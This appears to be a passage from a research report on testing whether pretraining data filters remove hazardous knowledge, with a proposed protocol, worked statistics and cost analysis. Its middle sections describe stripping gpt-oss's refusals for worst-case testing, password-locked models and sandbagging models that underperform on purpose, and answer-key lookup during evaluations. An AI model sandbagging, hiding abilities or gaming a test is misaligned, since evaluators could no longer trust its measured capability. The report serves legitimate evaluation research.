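On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time in both the feedback and no-feedback conditions. Answering again raised that to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. Even the 33% assumes that somebody can pick the right answer out of the model's attempts. Feedback also made a smaller but statistically clear difference on SWE-Bench Pro, and no statistically clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

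Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the model searching. Without it, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 2% ran out of tokens. With it, the models kept finding right answers through the first dozen or so submissions. But more than 90% of the failed runs with feedback also ended in repetition, even though the feedback showed that the answer was wrong.

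So these models rarely failed for lack of budget, and a method that pushed them towards new ideas might have found more. A filtered model could easily get stuck in the same way on a wrong guess about the missing subject. Its success curve would then be flat, and an evaluator might conclude that more effort couldn't help, even though different prompting would have helped.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

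Before OpenAI released gpt-oss for anyone to download, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals, then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on computer-security exercises.

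The biology version scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability either.

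The study shows how much a score can depend on elicitation. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer, but it beat the expert baseline after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to the browser.

Majority voting over more samples didn't raise the score on either of the two biology tests where the evaluators tried it, but it is a poor way to recover rare knowledge, so this is weak evidence about retries in general. For professional-level security exercises, the evaluators did extrapolate a pass@k curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75%.

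Even this effort had limits. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and their agent software basic. METR (2025) reviewed the methods as an outside party and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

The study establishes much less about filtering. Besides reusing GPT-4o's filter, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same cut. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

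Halving the data therefore seems to have had little effect. But half a dataset still contains most of the facts that appeared more than a few times in the whole, so this is a poor test of removing a subject altogether. o4-mini also differs from gpt-oss in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Wallace and colleagues never added the filtered documents back, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised the model's abilities further. These results give only weak support to Casper and colleagues' view that the filter on gpt-oss failed.

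### Tests with deliberately hidden abilities

A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because the evaluator failed to bring it out. Researchers can test their elicitation methods on models in which they have hidden an ability, because they then know the ability is there.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, further training on a single good demonstration often restored most of that ability.

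Recovering the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives a model little to learn from. When many of the demonstrations were wrong, part of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, often worked too, but it did worse when the locked model produced few right answers to reward.

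In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, or "sandbagged". A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models using prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activations, and classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

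Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks did not. The demonstration sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a higher score after training doesn't prove a model was sandbagging.

These results offer an easy check on a filtered model. If a handful of demonstrations raises its score sharply, the model probably already had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' extra training on quiz questions was similar to this check and barely raised either model's score, which suggests that the original scores didn't understate the models' knowledge by much. But the quiz questions left out the hazardous subject, and Taylor and colleagues' result shows that training on neighbouring tasks can leave an ability hidden.

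The models' responses to specialist training are stronger evidence. The filtered models resisted training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, whereas the password-locked models needed one example or a few hundred to recover their hidden abilities. If an ability takes that much text to produce, the model more likely learned it from the text than had it all along.

None of these studies used a filtered model, and a trained habit of underperforming is not much like partial knowledge of a fact learned from a few documents that filtering missed. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent in the model than the ones they planted, and so harder to recover. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that secrets were so easy to extract from most earlier test models that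 success on them is weak evidence that a method works.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) provides a more natural test with Qwen3 models, which have learned facts about certain sensitive topics but conceal them because of their training. Worked examples in the prompt and further training for honesty were among the best ways to get the models to state these facts.

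### Which way the error runs

Suppose a brief test gives the unfiltered twin 40% and the filtered model 10%. More effort will raise both scores, but it could do so in very different ways:

| | Unfiltered twin | Filtered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief test | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| More effort, if it mostly helps the filtered model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| More effort, if it mostly helps the twin | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

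The brief test understates what the filtered model can do whichever of these happens. If more effort gives 60% and 45%, the brief test overstated the protection by 15 points. If it gives 80% and 15%, it understated the protection by 35 points. In general,

gap after more effort = gap on the brief test + twin's gain − filtered model's gain

The ratio of tokens the filtered model needs to those its twin needs for the same score also depends on how much the filtered model improves with more effort. If it reaches 45% with 100 times as many tokens, it needs less than 100 times the twin's tokens to match the twin's original 40%. If it reaches only 15%, it needs more than 100 times as many.

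More effort can also widen the gap between two models' scores while lowering their ratio. If it raised the unfiltered twin's score from 40% to 60% and the filtered model's from 10% to 20%, the gap would grow from 30 points to 40, but the ratio would fall from four to three. Anyone who says that under-elicitation makes a filter look better than it is should therefore say which measure they mean.

How more effort changes the gap also depends on how much the twin can still improve. If the twin already scores 95%, more effort can hardly raise its score, so the gap will probably shrink. If both models score zero because the task is too long for the budget or because both refuse to answer, the gap can only grow. O'Brien and colleagues' twin scored 53% on WMDP-Bio, so both models had plenty of room to improve.

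### What the evidence favours

For facts that a filter has removed completely, the evidence suggests that brief tests understate the gap between the filtered model and its unfiltered twin. The twin encodes more of the filtered subject, so Calderon and colleagues' results imply that it should gain more from thinking for longer.

The closest thing to a direct measurement, Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, supports the same conclusion. After one attempt, the model trained on facts about these authors scored 12 points higher than the model that wasn't. After 16 attempts, the gap was 28 points, so a single-attempt test would have missed more than half of it. The models were tiny, and nobody knows if the pattern holds for larger ones.

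If the filter leaks, a test without reasoning would probably overstate the protection instead, because the leftover facts would be rare ones, which reasoning helps most. In Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning cut the gap in recall between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12 or 13. It might shrink the gap between a leaky filtered model and its unfiltered twin in the same way.

The feedback results are harder to apply. A model gains from feedback only when its first answer is wrong, so the filtered model has more chances to benefit. McFadyen and colleagues also saw signs that newer models gained less from answering again on Humanity's Last Exam, probably because they got more questions right the first time, but six models are weak evidence. If a filtered model behaves like the weaker models, feedback would narrow the gap on questions with few plausible answers but barely help with a fact that has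 a million possible values.

Larger token budgets helped the stronger models more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones kept improving as the budget grew. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, one recent model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens, and the same rate on tasks that take about 4 hours when given 50 million. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster.

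The older models were worse than the newer ones at planning and reasoning, whereas a filtered model has nearly all of its twin's general ability and lacks only some knowledge. So the newer models' larger gains from a big budget don't imply that the twin would gain more than the filtered model. When a result follows from the remaining science, the twin may remember the answer while the filtered model has to work it out, and in that case a large budget would help the filtered model more. As models get better at using large budgets, short tests will probably overstate the protection on such tasks by a growing margin.

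The clearest case of overstated protection concerns access to documents rather than token budgets. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test showed that a closed-book score greatly exaggerates the protection against a user who has the right document. Leaving out further training on the missing subject also overstates protection, because that training would help the filtered model more than its unfiltered twin, which has already learned most of the material.

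Sceptics are right that filtering looks better than it is in tests that withhold documents and specialist training, but they are probably wrong about tests of plain recall after a thorough filter. Almost no published evidence covers the cases in between. No study has let a filtered model and its unfiltered twin reason for millions of tokens on the same problems, or given both models a search tool and an open-ended scientific task. AISI thinks that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, and its results come mostly from software and cybersecurity. It is unknown whether a filtered model could use a large budget to reconstruct a missing piece of biology or medicine.

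### Can evaluators try too hard?

Developers can reply that strong elicitation has the opposite fault, because it gives the model help that the users of concern don't have. The best example is perfect feedback. Suppose a filtered model can narrow a question down to 20 equally likely answers, one of which is right, and its unfiltered twin answers correctly 80% of the time. If an evaluator tells the filtered model whether each answer is right, the model will always succeed within 20 answers, and the evaluator would report that the filter gives no protection. But a user who can't check the answers has a 5% chance of picking the right one, compared with 80% using the twin.

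McFadyen and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for a similar reason, since a model that can keep answering will eventually pick the right answer. The 25.2-point gain with feedback is a reasonable estimate for someone who has a reliable checker, but even the 9.3-point gain is a generous estimate for someone who doesn't.

Expertise can distort a test in the same way. Wallace and colleagues say that building some of their biology training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing they can afford. A test that uses everything a well-funded laboratory has will overstate what a lone novice could get from either model. The effect on the gap between the models again depends on which one the extra help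 favours.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats evaluators as stand-ins for the people who might misuse a model. If the evaluators have at least as much skill and labour as those people, their result should be a safe upper limit on what those people could get the model to do. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try.

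That limit holds only for the methods available when the evaluators ran the test. A developer can retest a model it keeps on its own servers as methods improve, and withdraw it if necessary, but it can't take back parameters it has released. Redwood Research doubts that any team could substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would have. An evaluation that looks excessive for today's novices may therefore be a reasonable guide to what novices can do in a year or two.

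The objection is also weaker for work that only one person has to do. Removing a model's refusals takes skill, but Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, so a novice doesn't need that skill. However, each user needs feedback on new answers for every task, and if that feedback requires an expert or a laboratory, downloading someone else's model doesn't provide it.

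## How should a filtered model and its unfiltered twin be compared, and what would the ratio tell a decision-maker?

Nobody has published success curves for a filtered model and its unfiltered twin over a wide range of budgets, but methods for measuring them exist. The design below combines these methods and uses medicine, invented facts, mathematics and software as proxies for a hazardous subject.

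### A protocol for the comparison

The two models should differ only in the filter. They need the same design and number of training tokens. They also need about the same share of scientific text, which falls when a filter deletes biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues kept this share roughly steady in the last stage of training their weakly filtered model by replacing the deleted documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved.

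Both models then get the same post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. The same post-training can still affect the two models differently. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models generalised better from refusal training on medical questions than the unfiltered model did. If the filtered model refuses more often, the ratio will partly measure refusals, so evaluators should compare versions without refusal training.

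The tasks should come in four groups, each with its own ratio:

- **Arbitrary facts**, such as a drug's brand name or details of an invented town.
- **Results that follow from general science**, such as a drug's likely side effects or a deleted theorem.
- **Multi-step work**, such as writing a program that uses a deleted algorithm and passes hidden tests.
- **Control tasks** from a subject the filter left alone.

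The ratio on the control tasks should be close to 1. If it is 3, either the filter has damaged the model's general ability or the evaluators have handled the two models differently. Rathi and Radford used a control of this kind, a set of everyday instructions worded much like their health questions but unrelated to medicine.

Each model attempts every task under three conditions: with no outside help, with a fixed library of general textbooks, and with web search. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered well once they had the relevant abstract, so the ratio for arbitrary facts will probably fall sharply when the model can search.

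Web search also lets a model find the test's answer key. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. Unlike finding the missing textbook, finding the answer key isn't something a real user could do. Evaluators can use unpublished questions and read the search logs to tell the two apart.

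Both models should get the same range of token budgets, say up to 10 million, with five runs per task. McFadyen and colleagues used the same agent software for all the models in their main experiment, and repeated any run in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes. Without such a rule, delays caused by a slow server can be mistaken for a model's failure. They warn that a shared setup makes results comparable but may not bring out everything a model can do.

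To elicit both models equally, a team should give each the same number of hours and the same tuning budget, though the prompts can differ. If the team spends 80 hours perfecting prompts for the twin and then copies them to the filtered model, the filtered model will probably look less capable than it is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the European Union, gives similar advice. It calls for identical scoring in every case, but accepts that prompts and settings may need to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

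In the same guidance, AISI advises evaluators to tune on different tasks from those they report, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning. That would leave too few final tasks for a precise ratio here, so 40 tuning tasks and 100 final tasks per group would be a better split. AISI also recommends a pilot study, which would show whether 10 million tokens is close to enough.

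To control for guessing, evaluators can give every question a decoy, an equally plausible wrong answer. For an invented fact, they can flip a coin to choose which of two values goes into the unfiltered training text and use the other as the decoy. A model that never saw the text should give the right value about as often as the decoy. If the filtered model gives the right value on nine questions and the decoy on eight, it is almost certainly guessing.

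The graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. They should see the answers in random order with identifying details removed, and guess the source of each one to test whether the blinding worked. If a language model does the grading, people need to re-grade a sample of the answers.

The testing is affordable. Running four groups of 100 tasks five times each, under three conditions and on two models, takes 12,000 runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one large set of agent tests cost $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that rate, this study would cost about $22,000. At $10 a run, the average for AISI's 50-million-token cybersecurity runs, it would cost $120,000.

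Training a second large model costs far more. A developer could train a small pair instead. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering has more effect in larger models, so a small pair may understate the ratio.

### From raw counts to a ratio

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose evaluators run each model once on each of 100 tasks whose answers follow from general science, with no outside help and a cap of 10 million tokens per run. The unfiltered twin gets 86 right and 8 wrong, and reaches the cap on the other 6 before finishing. The filtered model gets 58 right and 14 wrong, and reaches the cap on the other 28.

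The evaluators then sort each model's successful runs by length:

| Successful run, from shortest to longest | Twin's tokens | Filtered model's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| 25th | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 34th | 17,000 | 800,000 |
| 40th | 24,000 | 1.4 million |
| 50th | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 61st | 90,000 | Not reached |
| 67th | 150,000 | Not reached |
| 75th | 400,000 | Not reached |
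| 84th | 3 million | Not reached |

With 100 runs, the 50th success marks the budget that gives a 50% success rate. That budget is 40,000 tokens for the twin and 4 million for the filtered model, a ratio of 100.

The other rows give the uncertainty. At the budget where the true success rate is 50%, the number of successes in 100 runs varies like the number of heads in 100 coin flips, which is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. So that budget probably lies between the 40th and 61st successes. The same reasoning gives the 17th and 34th successes for the 25% level, and the 67th and 84th for the 75% level.

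| Success rate | Twin's tokens (95% interval) | Filtered model's tokens (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10,000 (6,000 to 17,000) | 300,000 (120,000 to 800,000) | 30 (10 to 91) |
| 50% | 40,000 (24,000 to 90,000) | 4 million (1.4 million to over 10 million) | 100 (27 to unknown) |
| 75% | 400,000 (150,000 to 3 million) | Over 10 million | Over 25 (lower limit 3.3) |

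The intervals for the ratio combine the two models' errors on a logarithmic scale. At the 25% level, the filtered model's estimate is 2.5 times its lower limit, and the twin's upper limit is 1.7 times its estimate. The square root of (ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.7)² is 1.06, which corresponds to a factor of 2.9. Dividing the estimated ratio of 30 by 2.9 gives a lower limit of about 10.

This method treats the two models' errors as unrelated, but both models attempted the same tasks, so the intervals are probably too wide. With the full data, a better method is to draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, keep both models' runs on each task together, recalculate the ratio, and repeat this several thousand times. This also works with five runs per task.

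The ratio of "over 25" at the 75% level is the 10-million-token cap divided by the twin's 400,000 tokens, so it doesn't mean that the filter protects less there than at 50%. To show a ratio of 1,000 at that level, the evaluators would need a cap of 400 million tokens. The lower limit of 3.3 is much lower than the headline figure because the twin's own 75% budget is so uncertain.

The filtered model might still reach 75% with a higher cap, since 28 of its runs were unfinished. If 30 runs had ended in wrong answers and only 12 were unfinished, it could not have exceeded 70% on these tasks, however long the runs lasted. In that case, the evaluators should report that single runs can't reach 75% at any budget, and separately measure what a user gains by starting again.

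If the runs had different caps, the evaluators would need survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until something happens. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, a 2026 version of the marshmallow test, already applies it to language models. The event is an agent announcing that it has eaten the marshmallow, and agents that hold out to the end are censored. The results are plotted as a Kaplan-Meier curve, calculated by multiplying the shares of agents that hold out at each step, with 95% intervals from the Greenwood formula.

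The standard Kaplan-Meier method needs a change here because a run can also end in a wrong answer. Treating wrong answers as censored would assume that those runs could still have succeeded, which overstates the success rate, especially for a model that is often wrong. Jiang and colleagues' competing-risks analysis avoids this. It also uses a single fitted model to predict the success rate at any token cap and, from that, pass@k. Evaluators could therefore use it to look for the cap at which each twin needs the least inference to succeed. Jiang and colleagues tested the pass@k predictions on mathematics questions with up to ten attempts, which is a small part of the range needed here.

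Evaluators could also compare restricted means, the kind of average the laboratory trial used for growing cells. Here, a restricted mean would count every run without a success as having used the full budget. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the equivalent in steps. But if the filtered model never succeeds, its restricted mean equals the budget cap, and evaluators can change the ratio just by moving the cap. The budget each model needs to reach a stated success rate, reported as "over" the cap if the model never reaches that rate, is easier to interpret.

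The evaluators should choose the success rates and the cap before they see any results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever of 30, 100 and "over 25" suits them.

### Who a given ratio stops

To judge whether the extra inference is affordable, a decision-maker needs a price as well as the ratio. At $5 per million tokens, the 50% budgets in the example cost 20 cents with the twin and $20 with the filtered model, so this hundredfold increase would stop hardly anyone.

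Suppose instead that a harder task costs $50 with the twin and $500 with the filtered model. Someone with $20 can't afford it with either model, someone with $100 can afford it only with the twin, and someone with $100,000 can afford it with both. For a single result, the filter changes the outcome only for people whose budgets lie between the two costs.

The number of people stopped depends on how budgets are distributed. If budgets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 to $1 million, a tenfold rise in cost from $50 would stop a fifth of users, and a hundredfold rise would stop two-fifths. Nobody knows the real distribution among people who want to do harm, and those with the most money may not be the most likely to try.

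The cut-off isn't sharp either. In the worked example, a user who can pay for 300,000 tokens succeeds 25% of the time with the filtered model and about 70% with the twin. The filter also limits rich users who want many results, since $100,000 buys 2,000 results from the twin at $50 each, but only 200 from the filtered model at $500 each.

For an upper end, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes a non-state attacker comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code applies this profile to model theft, not to misuse of a model's answers. A filter would need a ratio of roughly 20,000 to raise the cost of a $50 task beyond such a group's budget. These sums leave out the cost of checking answers, which can be much larger than the cost of tokens.

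### How falling prices erode the protection

Suppose a result costs C with the twin and R × C with the filtered model. If the price of equal performance falls r-fold each year, then after t years the filtered route costs R × C ÷ r^t. It has fallen to C when r^t = R, which gives

t = ln R ÷ ln r

After that time, a user who could only just afford the twin at the start can afford the filtered model, so the filter no longer protects against that user. The ratio between the two models may still be R, because the twin has become cheaper too.

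The best estimate of r comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). They multiplied the tokens that models used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, and compared models with equal scores. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for the money. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they took the trend for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and removed the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure of 3.22 for graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and puts the part due to hardware at about 1.3.

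These rates give very different lifetimes for a ratio of 10 and a ratio of 1,000:

| Yearly fall in price | R = 10 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 3.22-fold (algorithms only) | 2.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 1.3-fold (hardware only) | 8.8 years | 26 years |

Because of the logarithm, a ratio 100 times as large lasts only three times as long.

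Other estimates of r vary widely. Epoch AI, looking at an earlier period, found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found falls of 31-fold for the highest scores on the science questions and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

At the slow end, Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, declines of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship prices showed almost no trend. These are prices per token, so they don't reflect any change in how many tokens a correct answer takes.

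*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no detectable yearly fall in energy per benchmark point across all the models tested on fixed hardware, but the best models used 5 to 32 times less energy per point than the oldest. A user who wants to save energy would pick one of the best, so 5-fold to 10-fold is the more relevant range for someone who can switch models every year.

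Someone who keeps using the same filtered model gains from cheaper hardware, better serving software and competition between providers, but not from better-trained models, because the parameters don't change. That range is therefore wrong for them, and the lifetime could be closer to the bottom row of the table. The faster rates apply when each new generation is also filtered and reaches the missing results more cheaply. If filtering has more effect in larger models, as Rathi and Radford found, R may grow from one generation to the next and offset some of the fall in price.

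Falling token prices don't make experts or laboratories cheaper. If a result costs $10,000, with $9,000 for expert checking and $1,000 for tokens, a 5-fold fall in token prices reduces the total only to $9,200.

### Substitutes set a ceiling

Nobody has to use the filtered model. If a result costs $50 with the twin and $5,000 with the filtered model, but $150 with some other developer's unfiltered model, a sensible user pays $150. The measured ratio is 100, but the effective ratio is 3. In general,

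effective ratio = the lower of (filtered model's cost, cheapest substitute's cost) ÷ twin's cost

An unfiltered open-weight model is often the most obvious substitute. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and mid-range prices were open-weight, while closed models led at the highest levels of performance. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. The ceiling on the extra effort that a filter on a leading closed model can add could therefore be high for tasks that no open model can do yet, but fall sharply within a year if the open models that catch up are unfiltered.

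A search engine is nearly free, but the user has to know what to look for and understand the results. Suppose finding and reading the right papers takes a specialist 3 hours and a novice 60. If both value their time at $20 an hour, this substitute costs the specialist $60 and the novice $1,200. Dividing by the unfiltered twin's $50 cost gives a ceiling of 1.2 for the specialist and 24 for the novice.

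The option of hiring an expert limits how much someone would put into getting the same work from a model, and that limit is higher for hazardous work than for ordinary work. A programmer will debug almost anyone's software for $100 an hour, but most experts would refuse to help with a weapon, and some would call the police. The fee doesn't include the difficulty of finding a willing expert without being reported.

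Users can also combine these, which lowers the ceiling further. If the filtered model can do nine of ten steps, the user needs a substitute for only one, and might pay an expert $200 for the missing fact instead of $5,000 for the whole job.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance, similarly advises developers to judge a model's added risk against the tools malicious actors already have. This is a fair way to measure the effect of one filter but a poor reason for everyone to give up on filtering. Each of five developers could truthfully say that the other four models make its own filter pointless, although filtering all five would raise the ceiling on the ratio. A decision-maker should look at the ratio both with and without today's substitutes, since the ratio without them shows what coordinated filtering could achieve.

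### What official guidance requires

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this kind of comparison. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

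The appendix on model evaluations, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers that sign the Code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors they are worried about. They can do this by, for example, adapting test-time compute, tools and fine-tuning. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

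If a decision that a model is acceptably safe depends on a particular safeguard, the appendix also requires developers to test how well that safeguard works, including against fine-tuning attacks, and to consider how likely its effectiveness is to change. This seems to apply to filtering, which could become less effective if reaching hazardous results with a filtered model became cheaper. The protocol above would need a fourth condition to meet the Code's requirement on fine-tuning.

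The appendix sets no minimum token budget and doesn't require developers to train an unfiltered twin. It says evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, which would arguably include a twin if the developer had one. Without a twin, a developer can follow the appendix closely and still have no ratio to report.

In its draft, NIST asks developers to get the best performance they can from a model and, when interpreting the results, to allow for any gap between the evaluators' resources and a threat actor's. A success curve suits this well, because a reader can find the threat actor's budget on it. NIST also suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards, which for a filter would mean testing the unfiltered twin. In January 2026, NIST released a separate draft on benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which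 it presents as preliminary and voluntary.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more specific guidance on reporting. It asks evaluators to report the reasoning effort they used, the uncertainty in their results, the number of trials and how they combined them. The guidance omits much of what the protocol needs because it doesn't cover agent evaluations or studies of human users. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice.

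Developers report less than a full curve. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's elicitation rules. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists test-time measures including flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

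Five attempts per question can show that a filter has an effect, but not how large the ratio is. If the twin is right on half its attempts and the filtered model on one in 200, pass@5 (the chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts) is 97% for the twin and 2.5% for the filtered model. On 20 such questions, the filtered model would have about a 60% chance of failing every one, and that result would look the same if it needed a million attempts per correct answer.
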